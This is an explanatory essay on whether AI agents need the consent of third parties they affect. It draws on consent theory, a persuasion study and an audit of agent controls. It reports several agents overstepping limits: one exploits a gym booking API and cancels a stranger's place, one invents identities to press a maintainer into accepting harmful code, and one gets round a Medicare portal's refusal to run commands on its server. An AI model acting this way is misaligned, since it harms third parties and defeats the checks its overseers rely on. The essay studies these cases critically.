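# Consent as a condition for AI agents' actions that affect other people

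## What does it mean for an AI agent to need someone's consent?

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out steps in outside systems, such as searching the web, filling in a form, sending a message or booking a table. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* explains that people can set up their own agent by giving a large language model access to such tools and a set of instructions. The person or organisation an agent works for is its principal. Much of what an agent does for its principal also affects other people, who never chose the agent and may not know it exists. One proposal for protecting them is that the agent should get their agreement before it acts on them or starts a relationship with them. Versions of that rule already govern surgery, contracts and the sharing of personal data, but its application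 to software that acts by itself is recent.

A minor incident at an Australian gym involved all the parties. Andrew Bird of Melbourne, who heads AI at an Australian firm according to The Indian Express (2026), was using OpenClaw, open-source software that turns an AI model into an agent by giving it access to websites and other programs. The model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Bird recalled in *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical* that he gave the agent permission to book classes because they filled up fast and he was tired of refreshing the page. The agent found that the gym's booking software often failed to check who was asking for what. It then used the software's API, the interface through which other programs send it requests, to book Bird into classes months before those places should have been available.

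Bird then asked whether the agent could move him up the waiting list for a class, where he was fourth. The agent sent a request to cancel the place of the member who was first, the system accepted it, and Bird moved up to third. He told the agent to put the member back, but it couldn't. The member would have to rejoin the list, and IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* points out that this meant going behind everyone already waiting, including Bird.

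ABC News, the Australian public broadcaster, reported the case on 10 August 2026, and the outlets that retold its story disagree on several details. Most say Bird asked whether he could move up, but Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) says he asked the agent to move him up, which would be an instruction rather than a question. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* says the stranger lost a place in the class, but the agent's message in the same article refers only to the waitlist. IBTimes UK says Bird took over first place, but removing one person would move him up only one place, and the agent's message gives the move as "from #4 to #3". PBS dates the event to August, but Sigmalive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a repost of the BBC's report, dates it to April.

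Bird's blog post, which he has since deleted, has less detail than any of these accounts. He wrote that the agent could cancel other members' reservations, not that it had cancelled one. The evidence for the removal is therefore what Bird told ABC and the agent's messages that ABC quoted. The software supplier has not given its own account; it said that it does not discuss specific security matters, according to Entrepreneur's *A Man Asked His AI Assistant to Book a Gym Class*. Nobody has publicly identified the removed member.

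An affected party is anyone other than the principal whose interests, property, data or opportunities the agent's action changes. That member is the most obvious one. The agent also improved the prospects of the members in second and third place, who each moved up one as well. The early reservations affected whoever would have wanted those places once booking opened, though nobody could list those people. The gym was affected too, because it lost control of its timetable.

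### Delegation, the gym's permission and the member's consent

Bird, the gym and the removed member could each have given permission without the others doing so, so describing the incident as an agent acting "without permission" leaves unclear whose permission was missing.

Delegation is the principal's grant of authority to the agent. Bird described his own: "I gave it permission to act on my behalf inside a real system." How far that grant reached is open to argument. A request to book classes does not obviously include cancelling a stranger's place, and Bird says he never intended that. If he had told the agent to cancel whoever was first, the delegation would have covered the cancellation, but the stranger would have been no better off. Bird could delegate only the powers he had, and he had none over another member's place. So it makes little difference to the removed member whether Axios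 or the other outlets have Bird's wording right.

The gym's permission concerns its own system and rules. The booking software accepted the cancellation, but that didn't mean the gym permitted it, and the booking limits shown to members on the gym's website suggested that it did not. Some of the software's other commands did check the requester's authority, according to the email that the agent wrote to the supplier about the flaw when Bird told it to. Such a check is a crude consent rule written in code, because it allows only the member who holds a place to give it up.

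Consent is a party's act of permitting something that would otherwise wrong them or breach their rights. In *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, the computer scientist Munindar Singh (2022) describes consent as the difference between borrowing and stealing. The physical act may be identical. In the gym case, only the removed member could have given consent, and nobody asked them.

The gym could have supplied consent on the removed member's behalf only indirectly, if members had accepted terms on joining that let it rearrange its waiting lists. Its power to move the member would then have come from the member's own earlier consent. That consent would have covered rearrangement by the gym, but not by another customer's software. The scope of a consent is the actions, purposes, persons and period it covers, and the consent does not apply outside that scope.

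### Why one side's wish is not enough

Singh describes granting consent as a social action by which the person who consents empowers the other, for instance by giving up any moral objection to what the other is about to do. On that description, nobody else can grant that person's consent. The objection to losing a place in the queue belongs to the member who holds the place. Even if Bird clearly tells his agent that he wants the place, and the agent understands him perfectly, the member's objection stands until the member drops it.

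The requirement is bilateral in that the agent needs both its principal's delegation and the affected party's agreement. Broader delegation does not make up for missing agreement. Much of the reaction to the gym case focused on delegation. ASD (2026), an alert from the Australian Signals Directorate, a government agency that advises on cyber security, treated the incident as a case of "specification gaming", in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves an objective but conflicts with the user's intention. That diagnosis concerns the gap between what Bird intended and what his agent did. If a principal really did want the stranger gone, an agent that carried out that wish would not be gaming its specification, but it would still leave the stranger off the list without the stranger's agreement.

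A bilateral agreement in the stricter sense takes effect only when both sides have accepted its terms. If Bird's agent had offered to swap Bird's confirmed place next week for the first member's place on this list, the swap would have taken effect only if the agent had Bird's authority to make the offer and the member accepted it. Consent can be simpler, since the member might just let Bird have the place and want nothing in return.

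The proposal usually requires affirmative consent, which a person gives by a positive act and not by silence. If the agent had written to the first member, "I will take your place at noon unless you object", and heard nothing, it would not have had affirmative consent. People may also consent by proxy, which means that someone else, or their own software, consents in their name. Whether a particular yes is free and informed enough to be valid, and whether a proxy had the authority to give it, are separate questions.

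### Notice, consultation and the confirmation prompt

Several weaker practices resemble consent closely enough that designers can mistake them for it.

Notice means telling people about an action without giving them the power to stop it. The removed member seems not to have had even notice, since IBTimes UK found nothing in the account to suggest that anyone explained why the booking had disappeared. With an explanation, the member could have rejoined the list sooner or complained to the gym, but it would not have been a request for consent. Singh traces the standard practice in computing to a doctrine of "notice and choice" from the 1960s, under which a company respects people's privacy if it discloses what it does with their information and asks them to accept. He thinks the choice is often empty in practice, because the terms are complex and not negotiable, so people accept whatever is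 on offer. In those cases, people get little more than notice.

Consultation goes further, because the agent asks people what they think and their answers may change what it does, but the decision stays with the agent or its principal. Suppose the agent asked the first member whether they would mind, and the member said they would. If the agent weighed this against Bird's eagerness and cancelled the place anyway, it would still have consulted the member properly. If it had needed the member's consent, it could not have cancelled the place after that answer.

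Confirmation prompts are the most likely source of confusion, because agent products already have them and their wording looks like a request for consent. Mint's *Your wish is an AI agent's command* describes how Muse, an agent from Meta, has a separate security system that makes sure a human is consulted before any major step, such as buying something or sending a message. ASD similarly recommends that a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly where the agent may deal with third-party services or other users. In both cases, the person who approves is on the principal's side. A prompt might well have saved the removed member's place, since Bird says he had no wish to cancel it, but that would have depended on Bird's decency. A less scrupulous user would have clicked "yes", and the prompt would then have recorded only a fuller delegation from the user, not the member's consent.

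### The photograph and the trolley

Singh gives the example of Alice, whose agent helps her share pictures through a mobile app. Posting a picture of Alice with her friends affects their privacy as well as hers. Even if the agent has Alice's consent, it must also obtain her friends' consent, "explicitly or otherwise". That phrase is looser than affirmative consent, since it seems to let the agent infer agreement. Singh adds that the agent may owe the friends a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of loyalty, which would reflect Alice's moral duty not to exploit them.

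Singh contrasts this with the trolley problem, a common example in machine ethics. A runaway trolley is heading for people tied to a track, and somebody must decide whether to switch it to another track, where it will kill different people. Singh repeats the legal scholar Barbara Fried's objections to such puzzles. The decider is a lone individual rather than an institution, the decision comes up only once, and its outcome follows almost directly and is known for certain. The reasoning also can't be extended to a larger and more varied set of cases. Real agents have to work under uncertainty and trade off risks over the long run, so Singh concludes that these puzzles offer little to research on responsible agents.

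The gym case supports Singh on most of these points. The agent did not know whether the cancellation would go through. It told Bird that it had "tested" the flaw on the person in first place, so the test itself caused the harm. Any other member's agent could have used the same flaw. The two customers were dealing with each other through an institution that could change its rules and its software. There was probably also time to ask the member in first place, whereas there is never time to ask the people on the track. But Singh's argument is about what to study, and it doesn't settle what an agent should do when someone will be hurt whatever it does and there is no time to ask.

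He would instead study how to design the shared system so that it produces as few outcomes as possible that the people in it would judge unethical, and how to design agents that respect the system's norms and their stakeholders' values. In the gym example, the supplier would add the missing check, and the agent would leave other people's bookings alone even without it. Singh wrote in 2022 that AI research used the notion of consent without interpreting it, and had no way to represent consent or reason about it.

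### Three strengths of the requirement

Singh generalises from the photograph to a rule that, for ethical behaviour, ideally "any party affected adversely, or potentially so, must consent to the first party's actions." Everyone whom the action would or might make worse off has to agree. Without the word "ideally", this is the strongest form of the requirement, and it can be called the adverse-effects version. Singh does not say what should apply when the ideal cannot be met.

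A less demanding version requires the agent to get consent only from people whose entitlements it would override. The agent is allowed to disappoint everyone else. An entitlement is a right over something, such as ownership of a bicycle or control over one's medical records, that others may not override without permission or legal justification. Whose consent the agent needs therefore depends heavily on what counts as an entitlement, and the choice between entitlements and interests is itself disputed.

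Under the default version, the agent must ask for consent unless a listed exception applies. The exceptions might include emergencies, ordinary competition or reporting a crime.

The three lead to much the same result for the cancellation. They differ on things that agents do every day, including some that involve the gym.

| What the agent does | Adverse-effects version | Entitlement version | Default version |
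|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the last free place in a class, within the gym's rules | Anyone else who wanted the place must agree | No other member need agree, since nobody holds the place yet | Nobody need agree, if the list exempts ordinary competition |
| Reserves a place months before booking opens | Everyone who would have tried for it later must agree, and so must the gym if it loses by it | The gym must agree, because the agent bypasses its control over bookings | The affected parties must agree; an exemption for ordinary competition would hardly cover breaking the rules |
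| Cancels the first member's place on the waiting list | The first member must agree | The first member must agree, if a place in the queue is an entitlement | The first member must agree, unless some listed exception applies |

The top row shows that the adverse-effects version, taken literally, covers too much. Even if Bird booked a class himself, he would make somebody else's chances slightly worse, and nobody thinks he needs to ask those people first. The entitlement version avoids this result but is weaker in the bottom row. A place in a queue is not property in any ordinary sense, so the rule protects it only once someone has decided that it is the member's to give up. The default version depends nearly entirely on its list. If the list is short, the agent has to ask almost everyone. A list long enough to cover all the ordinary ways of getting ahead of other people might, if carelessly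 written, cover the cancellation as well.

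## When does saying yes count as consent?

An agent that has to ask also has to recognise a valid answer. Suppose Bird's agent had written to the first member on the waiting list before cancelling anything, and the member had replied "yes". Whether that permitted the cancellation would depend on what consent is and how the agent obtained the reply.

Philosophers describe consent as a normative power, which means that a person can change what others may do by choosing to. For example, a punch is normally a battery, but in a boxing match it is lawful, even if it causes serious harm, because the boxer has consented (Legal Theory Blog, *Legal Theory Lexicon*, 2004). The legal scholar Heidi Hurd writes that consent "turns a trespass into a dinner party" (quoted in Simons, *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law*). In *The Moral Magic of Consent* (1996), she calls normative powers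 "remarkably magical" because a mere nod can remove a barrier to what other people do.

Consent releases someone from a duty they owed to the person who consents. For example, a member who gives up a place on the list releases Bird from his duty to leave that place alone, but Bird still has the same duties to everyone else.

Larry Alexander (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent (II)*, agrees with Hurd that consent changes obligations and that anyone who lacked this power would not be fully autonomous. But Hurd holds that a person who consents intends the other's act, while Alexander holds that they only give up their moral objection to it. He argues that nobody can intend someone else's act, and that people often feel relieved when someone they have given permission doesn't use it. His account fits reluctant agreement better, because a member who would rather keep the place but lets Bird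 have it as a favour has given up an objection without wanting Bird to take the place.

### A suitcase left at the airport

Hurd and Alexander both locate consent in the mind. The computer scientists Apeiron, Dell'Anna and colleagues (2025) describe this view and two others in *Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy*. On the second view, consent is an outward act of communication, and on the third, it requires both a mental act and an outward one. The views differ on a much-discussed example. A traveller leaves her suitcase at an airport, can't be bothered to go back for it and decides to let it go, but tells nobody. A stranger then takes it.

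If consent is a mental state, the stranger has not wronged the owner by taking the suitcase, because she had already given it up in her own mind. He may still deserve blame, because he had no reason to think she had. If consent is a communication, he has wronged her, because she never communicated her permission. He has also wronged her on the hybrid account, which requires both the mental state and the communication.

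The philosopher Neil Manson (2016), in *Permissive consent*, thinks the suitcase is a poor model for consent. Abandoning a thing gives up a right against everybody, whereas consent permits particular people to do particular things. A person who consents intends to change someone else's reasons for acting by getting them to recognise that intention. Nobody else can recognise a private thought, so Manson concludes that nobody can consent in the mind alone. He also rejects the hybrid account insofar as it treats the outward act as a report of a decision that has already produced the consent.

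The communicative and hybrid accounts disagree about another of Manson's examples. An employee owns an old motorcycle that she believes doesn't run. To please her boss, she says the boss may take it for a ride, planning to look surprised when it won't start. But it starts, and the boss rides off. The boss had consent on the communicative account, which requires only the words. The hybrid account also requires a sincere decision, so on that view the boss rode without consent, though blamelessly. Manson thinks the boss did not wrong the employee, who freely chose to say yes.

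Apeiron and colleagues adopt the hybrid account for their software, partly because both sides can rely on a visible act. Agents can only observe what people say, write or do, so they do not need philosophers to settle which account is right first. Suppose Bird's agent had predicted, from the first member's attendance record, that the member would not mind losing the place. Even if the prediction had been correct, the member would not have consented on the communicative or hybrid account. On the mental account, the agent might have wronged nobody, but only because its guess happened to be right.

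### What can spoil a yes

Even Hurd, who doesn't think consent requires an outward act, thinks the right state of mind gives only prima facie consent, which lacks moral force if it comes from youth, insanity or duress. Singh lists nine criteria for consent and groups them using the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's distinction between what is objectively true, what the speaker believes and intends, and what the social setting justifies. Visibility and free will belong to the first group, the next four criteria to the second and the last three to the third. The table applies the criteria to an offer by Bird's agent to swap his confirmed place next week for the first member's place on today's list.

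| Singh's criterion | What it requires | How the member's yes could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Others can observe the consent | The member writes nothing, and the agent infers agreement |
| Free will | Nobody coerces the person | The agent threatens to cancel the member's other bookings |
| Truth | The person's beliefs are true and complete | The member wrongly assumes that next week's class has the same teacher |
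| Capacity | The person is mentally fit | The member is heavily sedated after an operation |
| Cognition | The person has the right beliefs and intentions | The member thinks the message is a survey |
| Attention | The person uses their mental faculties | The member taps "accept" to clear the screen |
| Statutes | The person meets legal criteria, such as age | The member is too young to agree under the applicable rules |
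| Power | The asker does not subjugate the person | Bird is the member's manager and controls their pay |
| Honesty | The asker does not mislead the person | The agent falsely claims that today's class is full |

Voluntariness is easy to judge when the threat is obvious. In one of Manson's cases, a man says he will kill a woman unless she lets him kiss her hand, and she holds it out. A willing woman would make the same gesture, but here it doesn't give him permission. Hurd and Alexander disagree about why. Hurd draws on criminal law and argues that a threat defeats consent if it is strong enough to excuse a crime. Alexander objects that the person who gives in has done nothing that needs an excuse, and that there is no way to work out how large a threat must be to defeat consent. He thinks a yes given under an illegal threat is not consent at all.

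Consent given out of need is harder to judge than consent given under threat. Singh asks whether consent from someone desperate is right, but does not answer. Manson allows that people may consent reluctantly to the least bad of several poor options. A patient who agrees to surgery because the illness would be worse has still consented, and the surgeon did not cause the illness. But a person asking for consent can take advantage of desperation they did not cause, so identifying who or what caused it does not settle every case.

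Information and honesty overlap, because a lie usually produces a false belief. They differ when the person makes the mistake unaided, as with the teacher of next week's class. Singh says the person's beliefs must be complete, but his fuller explanation requires only that they include the relevant facts. Taken literally, completeness would invalidate nearly every consent. A fact is surely relevant if it would have changed the answer, so an agent that knows the teacher is different has good reason to say so. Honesty covers who is asking as well as what they ask for. Manson describes a man who pretends to be a woman's lover and asks to kiss her hand. She agrees, but the permission she gives is for her lover, so the impostor does not have it.

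People can be competent to consent without paying attention to what they agree to. Someone who clicks away a cookie banner unread has hardly used that competence. Abuse of power can undermine a yes even without a threat; the member in the table, for example, knows what Bird controls. The employee with the motorcycle was in a similar position. Manson stipulates that nobody coerced her, but she said yes to win her boss's favour. Singh's word "subjugated" is probably too strong to cover her case, so a designer who wanted to protect people like her would need a stricter rule.

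### How far a yes reaches, and for how long

Even a valid yes permits only what the person agreed to. In Manson's example, a train passenger lets someone take the seat beside her. That does not permit a different traveller to take it, or the first one to borrow her newspaper. Similarly, a member who gave Bird one place on one Tuesday would not have given his agent permission to take a place every Tuesday. This is easy to get wrong in software, because a stored "yes" looks the same whatever the question was.

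Consent can also end because people change their minds. In *Fickle Consent*, Dougherty imagines having an appointment to pierce the ear of a friend, Alfred, who has long wanted an earring. On the morning of the appointment, Alfred starts to worry that he isn't cool enough for one. If he now says no, the appointment doesn't give Dougherty the right to go ahead. Manson compares withdrawing consent to giving a command, because it puts the other person back under a duty.

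Apeiron and colleagues hold that someone who consented by a visible act can withdraw only by another visible act, so that neither side is caught unawares. In their example, a parent lends a child the car and goes to sleep, and the permission lasts through the night although the parent is no longer thinking about it. An agent that relies on this rule has to give people an easy way to withdraw and check whether they have done so before it acts, because afterwards it may be too late, as it was when Bird's agent could not restore the cancelled place. The harder an action is to undo, the more reason the agent has to wait between the yes and the action.

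### The affirmative standard

The rule that only an affirmative yes counts as consent comes from efforts to prevent sexual assault. In *Yes*, Im, Dimond and colleagues (2021) trace it to legal scholarship of the 1980s. Antioch College in the United States wrote it into its sexual offence policy in 1991. In the same decade, the Canadian Federation of Students ran a campaign with the slogan "No Means No". Critics objected that the slogan left women responsible for refusing, when social pressure often makes refusal hard. The affirmative standard instead makes the person who wants something responsible for asking. California wrote the standard into law in 2014, and New York followed.

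Im and colleagues applied the standard to social platforms, where people also do things to each other without asking. They drew five criteria from feminist, legal and computing research and used them to produce 35 design proposals.

Im and colleagues argue that consent has to be voluntary, meaning both freely given and enthusiastic. When they wrote, Twitter failed this test because any stranger could tag the holder of a public account in a post. Consent also has to be informed, with correct information in a form the person can use. Platforms make that difficult by letting users hide a history of abuse from the people they approach. Finally, consent has to be revertible, so that people can take it back at any time. Im and colleagues propose profile pages whose owners could undo posts, comments and tags, much as programmers undo a change to their code.

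Consent must be specific to an action or person. Someone who sends a partner an intimate photograph has not agreed to the partner passing it on. Consent must also be unburdensome: refusing must not be so hard that people give in. One proposal would let a stranger message a user only if one of the user's friends had previously started a conversation with that stranger, so that the user would not have to turn every stranger away.

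Their case for these designs is theoretical, and they concede that requiring complicated consent procedures everywhere would put a heavy burden on users. Enthusiasm is also a poor test of consent in ordinary dealings. It makes sense as a safeguard in sex, where people may go along with something they don't want, but nobody expects a gym member to be thrilled about giving up a place. The last criterion matters more for agents, and Singh's list has no direct equivalent. An agent can repeat a request with very little effort, and many agents can approach the same person, who has to spend time on every refusal. Someone who finally agrees just to make the messages stop has not freely consented.

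### When software does the asking

Agents may also be unusually good at getting people to say yes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues), a preprint that first appeared in June 2026, compares AI systems with several kinds of human persuader. It reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the main design, each person rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with either a human or an AI model, and rated the position again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

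The AI systems changed people's opinions more than any human group. The margin was 8.2 percentage points over 132 ordinary people, 5.6 over 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament, and 4.6 over 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters did worse than the AI even though they had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours on research. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but the AI still led by 4.1 points. It also beat professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm by 5.9 points.

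The AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from volume. It replied with an average of 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People could hardly tell true claims from false ones, since the share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other side had made things up.

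The fourth experiment is closest to consent, because the participants gave away their own money. Each could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to a canvasser or to Claude Opus 4.6, the model that Bird's agent used. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

These results do not make the donations invalid. The donors knew what they were giving and could have kept the money without penalty, and Singh's list of things that spoil consent does not include skilful persuasion. The sums were also tiny, and the participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, so the figures don't show how often an agent could talk someone out of a valuable right. The results do suggest that people are poor judges of whether an agent is being honest with them. If an agent gets a yes by making false claims,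 the person will probably not notice, and the consent will look sound to everyone. The participants were also not told whether they were talking to a human or an AI. Whatever the law requires agents to disclose, that fact is relevant to consent whenever it would have changed the person's answer.

When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. An agent that gets consent at the end of a persuasive conversation gets it when the effect is strongest, but the permission may last for months. The person might not agree again later, so the agent should ask again or let the permission expire.

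*Asking before arguing?*, a philosophical article on consent in argument, raises the worry that persuasion may threaten autonomy, because once people understand a reason, it affects their beliefs in ways they do not directly control. If that were enough to spoil consent, a surgeon could invalidate a patient's agreement by explaining the operation well. Ordinary persuasion leaves people able to examine and reject the reasons they are given, whereas manipulation interferes with that examination, for instance by deceiving people, inventing a deadline or exploiting a known weakness. One rough test is whether the person would still say yes after learning how the agent had obtained their agreement. A donor who found out that an agent had picked true facts for their effect might be annoyed, but could still rely on the facts. The case is less clear when an agent makes true claims faster than someone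 can think about them. The agent has been honest, but the person may never have given the request proper attention. Shorter messages and time to reply would remove much of the doubt.

A clear case of manipulation comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes an agent that tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project during a test of its cyber skills in July. Such projects have maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. The agent invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve its change, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The maintainer refused.

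AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards, and it found unsanctioned actions in only 10 of 122 runs. It can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. But the project already had a consent rule that nobody could change the code without a maintainer's approval, and the agent tried to manufacture that approval. If the maintainer had given in, the approval would have failed on both truth and honesty, because it would have rested on false beliefs about the code and about who was vouching for it. AISI is also unsure how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, which affects how we judge the agent but not whether the maintainer's approval would have been valid.

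## Does prior consent make AI agents more accountable?

In AISI's test, the maintainer's power to refuse kept the agent's harmful code out of the project. Supporters of prior consent want the same protection for anyone an agent's actions affect, partly because they believe it would make someone accountable for what agents do.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) takes its definition of accountability from Mark Bovens (2007), a scholar of public administration. An actor is accountable if it must answer to a forum that can question it, judge it, and require a correction or impose some other consequence. The forum might be a court, a regulator or an airline's complaints office. A forum can use a log of everything an agent did as evidence, but the log alone does not meet this definition. AI systems are not legal persons, as Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something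 a human hands it'* points out, so a person or an organisation has to answer to the forum.

### How asking first is supposed to help

Suppose two friends share an airline booking, and one of them tells her AI agent to move them both to a later flight. If the agent needs the second friend's consent, it first has to work out that the change affects her, which is easy to miss. Shi and DiFranzo note that access to a customer's account does not give authority over every traveller on it.

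To ask for a traveler's consent to a flight change, an agent has to describe the change, including the new departure time and any lost refund, while she can still do something about it. Her answer records what she allowed, so if she ends up on a flight two days later, an investigator can compare that outcome with her permission instead of knowing only what the agent did. She can also refuse the change. An auditor who reads the log a month later may understand the system better than she does, but wouldn't bear the consequences, such as missing the wedding she was traveling to.

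Refusing gives the affected person control over the action, but this isn't accountability in Bovens's sense, because the agent hasn't yet done anything that somebody must answer for. The disclosure and the record contribute more directly to accountability, because they let the person complain later knowing what happened and give the forum that hears the complaint a standard to judge it by.

All of this depends on the consent request being honest. Shi and DiFranzo warn that the system that took an action may also generate the explanation used to justify it. A consent request has a similar weakness, because the agent that will make the change also describes it.

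### What outsiders can see of the controls on agents

Shi and DiFranzo audited 63 public documents, released since 2020, to find out how much an outsider can learn about the controls on agents. They examined 46 research papers and 17 other items, such as technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They started from known sources on subjects such as tool use and security, then searched academic databases, official documentation and institutional reports. They included a document if it described a system that could do more than produce text in a single turn, disclosed at least one mechanism between the model and the outside world, and gave enough detail to code at least two functions. They later searched OpenAlex, a database of research publications, which returned 917 distinct records, but read only 15 of them and added none to the set.

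One coder marked each function as present, partial, unclear, absent or not applicable. A checkpoint counted as present only if the pause or review came before a consequential action, so a general promise of a "human in the loop" was usually marked partial. Recovery meant undoing or compensating for an outside effect, not retrying the task. A route to contest had to lead to a review or a remedy, so a feedback form with no documented review behind it did not count.

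| What the document describes | Clearly visible | Partly visible | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Monitoring or traces | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 | 15 | 18 | 0 |
| Checkpoints before consequential actions | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| Checks independent of the agent | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
| Recovery | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| A route to contest | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

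The rows that add up to 62 each leave out one document to which the function did not apply.

The contrast between the third row and the last matters most for affected parties. Thirty documents clearly acknowledged that agents affect other people, but only one clearly described how anybody could challenge an action, and it covered contestable AI in general, not a working agent. Shi and DiFranzo conclude that a system can be highly observable and still be unaccountable.

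The figures cover only what is publicly visible. There is no reason for a benchmark paper to describe an airline's complaints procedure, and a company may have good controls that it never publishes. Shi and DiFranzo say their counts cannot be used to estimate how often controls exist or work. They chose detailed documents, so the sample does not represent agents generally. No second coder checked the judgements, many of which were "partial", and a more generous coder could have raised the figures in the lower rows considerably. But the pattern held when they separated the research papers from the other documents, so academic writing habits probably don't explain all of it.

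The audit also has no category for asking the affected party, and it counts a checkpoint no matter who approves the action. Its results therefore suggest that accountability is incomplete, but they cannot show that consent would fix this.

### The Medicare portal

An incident in June 2026 tests the argument in a case where the affected party, the Australian government, could demand answers. OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental internal model by giving it research questions. The model lacked some of the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), one question was about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service,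 a portal with aggregate figures from the public health insurance scheme.

The portal denied the agent access to certain information. The agent then found a way to run commands on the server, where it retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI says its review found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

According to documents tabled in parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in order, the access happened at around 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian Eastern time. Other reports, including The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, give 18 June, which was still the date in the United States. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review that followed its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company emailed Services Australia,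 the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the access and at least 29 days after OpenAI found out.

A consent rule would have required the agent to get Services Australia's agreement before running anything on the agency's server. Services Australia would presumably have refused, leaving the agent with only the public figures. But the rule works only if the agent follows it, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* that this agent found a way around blocks that told it "no". The rule would not have forbidden anything new either, since OpenAI accepts in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that the access was unauthorised.

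The rule would have added more in the state of Victoria, where OpenAI's agents found an exposed access key and used it to query a health agency's reporting system. OpenAI says it is unclear how far the information should have been accessible. Its account mentions no refusal, so an agent that merely respected refusals could have gone ahead. Under an affirmative standard, the agent would have had to ask, because an exposed key doesn't show that anyone consented to its use. In New South Wales, a crime statistics bureau's public mapping tool supplied the credentials that the agent used. That looks more like standing permission, though it is doubtful whether the permission covered the operational logs that the system returned.

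Enforcement has to come from something the agent cannot ignore. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, and that an alarm goes off if they use the internet in ways they shouldn't. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* adds that this let OpenAI tell the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. The alarm helped OpenAI notify the government sooner, but it did not prevent that hack.

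A stricter system could block every attempt to change an outside server unless the agent had a matching permission, but it would first have to recognise the attempt. At Services Australia, the agent sent its instructions through the public reporting interface, which also receives ordinary queries, so a filter that checked only the destination would have let the instructions through.

The incident does support the claim that asking for consent identifies the people affected. Because the agents had asked nobody, OpenAI had to search the records of billions of runs to find out whose systems they had entered. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that by October the company had informed more than 100 organisations and was spending over US$500,000 a day on the search. Kwon agreed that the Services Australia breach might never have come to light without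 OpenAI's email. When an agent doesn't ask for consent, the people affected don't get the information a request would have given them. A consent requirement therefore gives forums the most information about agents that obey it, although they need information most urgently about agents that don't.

### Who carries the blame after a yes

Consent can also make accountability worse. Under the legal maxim *volenti non fit injuria*, no wrong is done to a person who consents. If a traveler agrees to let someone else's agent move her to a later flight, she can't complain afterwards that it did. A company that expects complaints therefore has a good reason to collect agreements.

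Joanna Smykowski, a New York attorney, told Live Science she does not think a company can avoid responsibility by saying that the AI acted on its own. A company that can't blame its software may instead blame whoever agreed to the action. That person then has to work out in advance what might go wrong. Shi and DiFranzo similarly argue that a vague confirmation prompt leaves users to check the agent's work without useful evidence. Other people affected by the action are in a worse position than users, because they usually can't see the agent's instructions and may gain nothing from its work.

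Some attention shifts to the affected party even when nobody has consented. Kwon suggested at the hearing that Australian organisations should invest more in protecting their websites. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports Albanese saying that the government's investigation would examine why its own systems had failed to detect the breach. Both points are sensible, but if an employee of Services Australia had clicked "allow" on a vague request for "additional statistics", the inquiry would probably have spent much of its time on that employee.

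On the usual view, consent permits an act but does not excuse doing it carelessly. A patient who agrees to an operation can't sue the surgeon merely for cutting, but can sue if the surgeon leaves a swab inside. Similarly, the second friend agreed to a later flight, so she can't complain merely that the agent changed her booking. She can still complain if the agent cancels the original seats before checking that the later flight has room, because she did not agree to be stranded.

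People can sometimes consent to the risk of carelessness too, and the maxim may then defeat a negligence claim. A company might seek this consent by having its agent write, "I sometimes make mistakes. Do you accept that?" But courts have been reluctant to treat knowledge of a danger as acceptance of it. In the English case of *Smith v Baker* (1891), a stone fell on a man who was drilling rock while a crane swung stones overhead. He had known about the danger, but the House of Lords held that continuing to work did not in itself show that he had accepted the risk. A request for permission should therefore leave out any release from liability, so that the friend can agree to the flight without also excusing whatever the agent does wrong.

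She must also be able to prove what she agreed to. Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, told Live Science that oversight should not rely on what an agent reports about itself. If the only record of her consent is a summary the agent wrote for its principal, the principal controls the evidence in any dispute. She should have her own copy of the exact request and her answer. Signed records between agents could provide this.

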